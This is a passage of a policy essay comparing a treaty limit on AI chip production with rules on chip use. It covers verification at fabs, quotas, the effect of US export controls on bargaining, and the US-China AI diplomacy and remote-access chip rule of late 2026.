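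Without a production limit, breaking the rules on use also becomes more dangerous each year. If output kept growing at its recent rate, a government that left the agreement at the end of 2029 would have roughly six times as many chips as under a freeze on computing power, assuming its share of the total was the same. It could put them to forbidden uses within days, whereas a government that had to make new chips would wait about five months for the first ones. A production limit therefore helps to protect the rules on use, which is the best argument for including both in one agreement.

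A strict limit on chip production, without rules on chip use, would hurt civilian users most. Rules on use would let them keep using chips, though with some difficulty. Under the 16-chip rule in MIRI's draft, a university laboratory could keep two servers of eight H100s each, but if it bought a third, it would have to move the servers to a monitored building.

A promise of further talks would add little to a production limit unless something happened when the talks failed. Negotiators could agree that the ceiling falls by 20% a year until there is a deal on how the chips are used. But if American companies make 32 million H100-equivalents a year and Chinese companies make 1 million, the first cut would reduce American output by 6.4 million and Chinese output by 0.2 million, so China could gain by stalling. An expiry date would instead reward whichever side wanted the limit to end. It might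 be better to keep the ceiling fixed while the talks continue, even though that would put less pressure on both sides to agree.

An agreement that began with monitoring alone would be the easiest to start, because governments would not have to agree on quotas while published estimates of Huawei's output still differ by a factor of four. A year of inspections would give them better figures. The agreement would need to base any later quotas on a year before the inspections began, so that nobody gained by expanding production in the meantime. China also has reason to be cautious, because Washington could use an inspector's list of the machines at SMIC to work out which spare parts to withhold. Inspectors from third countries could keep the details secret and publish only totals, but Chinese officials might not trust them to do so.

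A limit held in reserve might never take effect. With only the United States and China on the council, either could presumably block a ceiling, and the one that was expanding faster would have a motive to do so. Negotiators could instead write a ceiling for a given year into the treaty, which would take effect unless both members voted to raise it, so the side that wanted no ceiling would have to persuade the other.

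The most promising combination is probably an agreement that begins with monitoring and sets a date for a production ceiling to take effect. Monitoring can start with existing methods, and the set date keeps the monitoring-only stage from becoming permanent. Rules on how chips are used could follow as the means of checking them improve. But if dangerous systems arrived within two or three years, this sequence would be too slow, and governments would have to restrict existing chips at once with whatever checks they had.

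### The case for starting with production

Few plants make AI chips, and the chips are easy to count. Inspectors can also check a production limit without access to models or customers' data. An American laboratory that would never let a Chinese inspector see its training code might not much mind that inspector counting packaged chips at a plant in Taiwan.

A production limit would also constrain countries that are slow to join a treaty on use. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing a halt elsewhere, the next developers would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Those developers would depend on chips from the same few factories, so a production limit would restrain them from the first day, although they could still outbid other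 buyers or rent chips.

Starting early would also leave fewer untracked chips for inspectors to find later. According to Epoch AI, the chips alleged to have been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025 already had a quarter as much computing power as all the chips China had legally imported or made.

Governments could support the limit for different reasons. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that superintelligent AI would escape human control, but they point out that others might support a halt because they fear mass unemployment or war. A limit on chip production could attract the same supporters, and perhaps people who dislike how much power and water data centres use. Such a coalition might be fragile, since each group would want the limit set at a different level.

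### The case against

A production limit does not cover existing chips. A laboratory with enough of them could train a dangerous model while its government complied fully with the treaty, and the public might think the problem was under control.

A production limit could also give developers who cannot buy more chips a stronger reason to look for better algorithms, which would help anyone with hidden chips. Plan A instead slows research on algorithms and lets most progress come from more chips, because supervised chips are easier to control. But scarce chips would also leave researchers with fewer experiments, which could slow their work on algorithms, and it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

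Some readers of the AI Futures Project's plan think its restrictions on research are too weak. One argued that researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to punish people for sharing new findings. A defender of the plan replied that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. A treaty covering only chip production would avoid this dispute because it would not address the risk of such a discovery.

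A limit would also preserve current advantages for some time. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds or who inspects sites with military links. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he expects those concessions to make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment enforced by technology.

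A production limit removes some of these questions, because neither side has to share algorithms or agree on which models are too capable. The remaining dispute would be over quotas. Beijing could object to a Chinese share based on present output, and the Senate could object to one close to America's. A Chinese quota that started low and rose each year would let both governments claim a gain, but it would also give the United States more reason to withdraw each year.

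The last objection is that a separate production limit could use up concessions that each side needs for later talks on the use of chips. If the United States relaxed its export controls to get China to sign the limit, it would have less to offer in those talks. Negotiators could reduce this problem by having the United States offer chips instead of chipmaking machines. Chips wear out sooner, so China would have to keep buying them, and the United States could stop deliveries if the talks on use made no progress.

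### Whether export controls help or hurt a deal

American supporters of export controls often argue that the controls provide bargaining power. IFP recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment so that the United States has "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of automated AI research. The same plan calls for a fully verifiable data centre, public funding for verification research and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing abroad without anyone's help. On this view, controls and verification are compatible, because a country that is behind and cannot catch up quickly has more reason to accept a truce, and better verification makes the truce safer to sign. Plan A similarly assumes that China will like an enforced tie because it is losing the race.

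Opponents reply that the controls lead Beijing to see every American proposal on chips as an attempt to hold it down. In 2024 Chinese negotiators reportedly tied progress on AI safety to the removal of controls, which fits this view. It also fits the opposing view, since China was evidently willing to bargain for their removal. The controls also complicate a treaty by encouraging China to build its own supply chain, which means more plants for inspectors to visit and fewer foreign suppliers who could enforce the rules.

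This bargaining power shrinks as China makes more of its own chips. Suppose China makes 500,000 H100-equivalents in a year and the United States offers to sell it 1 million more, which would triple its supply. If Chinese output then grew by 136% a year, the rate DIGITIMES forecast for its chip shipments in 2026, China would make 6.6 million three years later, and the same offer would add only 15%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tries to develop its own chips, although he thinks it is probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

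Both views are partly right, depending on how the United States uses the controls. They can help produce a deal if it says what China would have to do to have them relaxed, but they give China nothing to bargain for if they change for unrelated reasons. So far the United States has not linked them to any limit on AI. It allowed sales of the H200 to China in January 2026 without getting such a limit in return, and in November it tightened the rules on overseas data centres without offering to loosen them.

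### The diplomacy of late 2026

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that Trump and Xi also agreed on a channel for AI safety.

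On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its new rule on remote access to chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in Southeast Asian data centres that held chips they could not buy. The rule requires licences for larger supplies and obliges centres serving these companies to identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil will also need licences for advanced chips, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the licence requirement for those five countries if they report on their chips, according to The Vanguard USA. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to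 get a licence.

The rule also formally ended a Biden-era worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the government had never enforced. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule after reports that the Commerce Department had failed to stop smuggling. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. This exemption makes commercial sense but is hard to police, because a chip that recommends videos can usually also train a language model.

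The timing provides limited evidence on whether controls damage talks. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have put off restrictions on one chip customer to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reports. The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead despite a new control, and the two leaders reached an understanding on military AI, though nobody can tell whether the talks would have achieved more without the control.

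The understanding is that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times quotes Bessent as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved, and that this has nothing to do with the competition between them. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. In 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. Inspectors could not easily check either promise, because the human role in a decision leaves little for outsiders to see.

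The leaders were vague about AI more generally. China's official news agency said that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both sides wanted at least minimal safeguards. The Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* says that when asked what these would be, he answered that they had not gone into definitions. He also said at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. It would be hard to reconcile this position with treaty inspectors in American chip plants.

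In September, Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow AI, but calls to slow it have continued. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and that researchers would have to leave their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA reports both statements but mentions no plan from either for limiting chips.

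None of these agreements, rules and appeals includes a limit on chip production, a promise to report output or access to chip factories for foreign inspectors. The November rule comes closest to counting chips, because it will require data centres and exporters to collect information on who uses them. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there must disclose their chip imports and power use. A future treaty body could use both sets of records. But the American rule targets China and a few other countries, and it does not limit what American companies buy or make.

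The dialogue could prepare for a production limit through what diplomats call confidence-building measures, without committing anyone to the limit. The two governments could start by exchanging yearly figures for the AI chips their companies make, using the same definition of a chip, and by giving notice of new fabs and packaging plants. Each could then invite a small team to count one month's output at a plant that makes older chips, where there are fewer secrets to protect. Companies would learn what inspectors need to see, and inspectors would learn how large a discrepancy can be when the reporting is honest. If the trial failed, both governments would find out before giving up any production.
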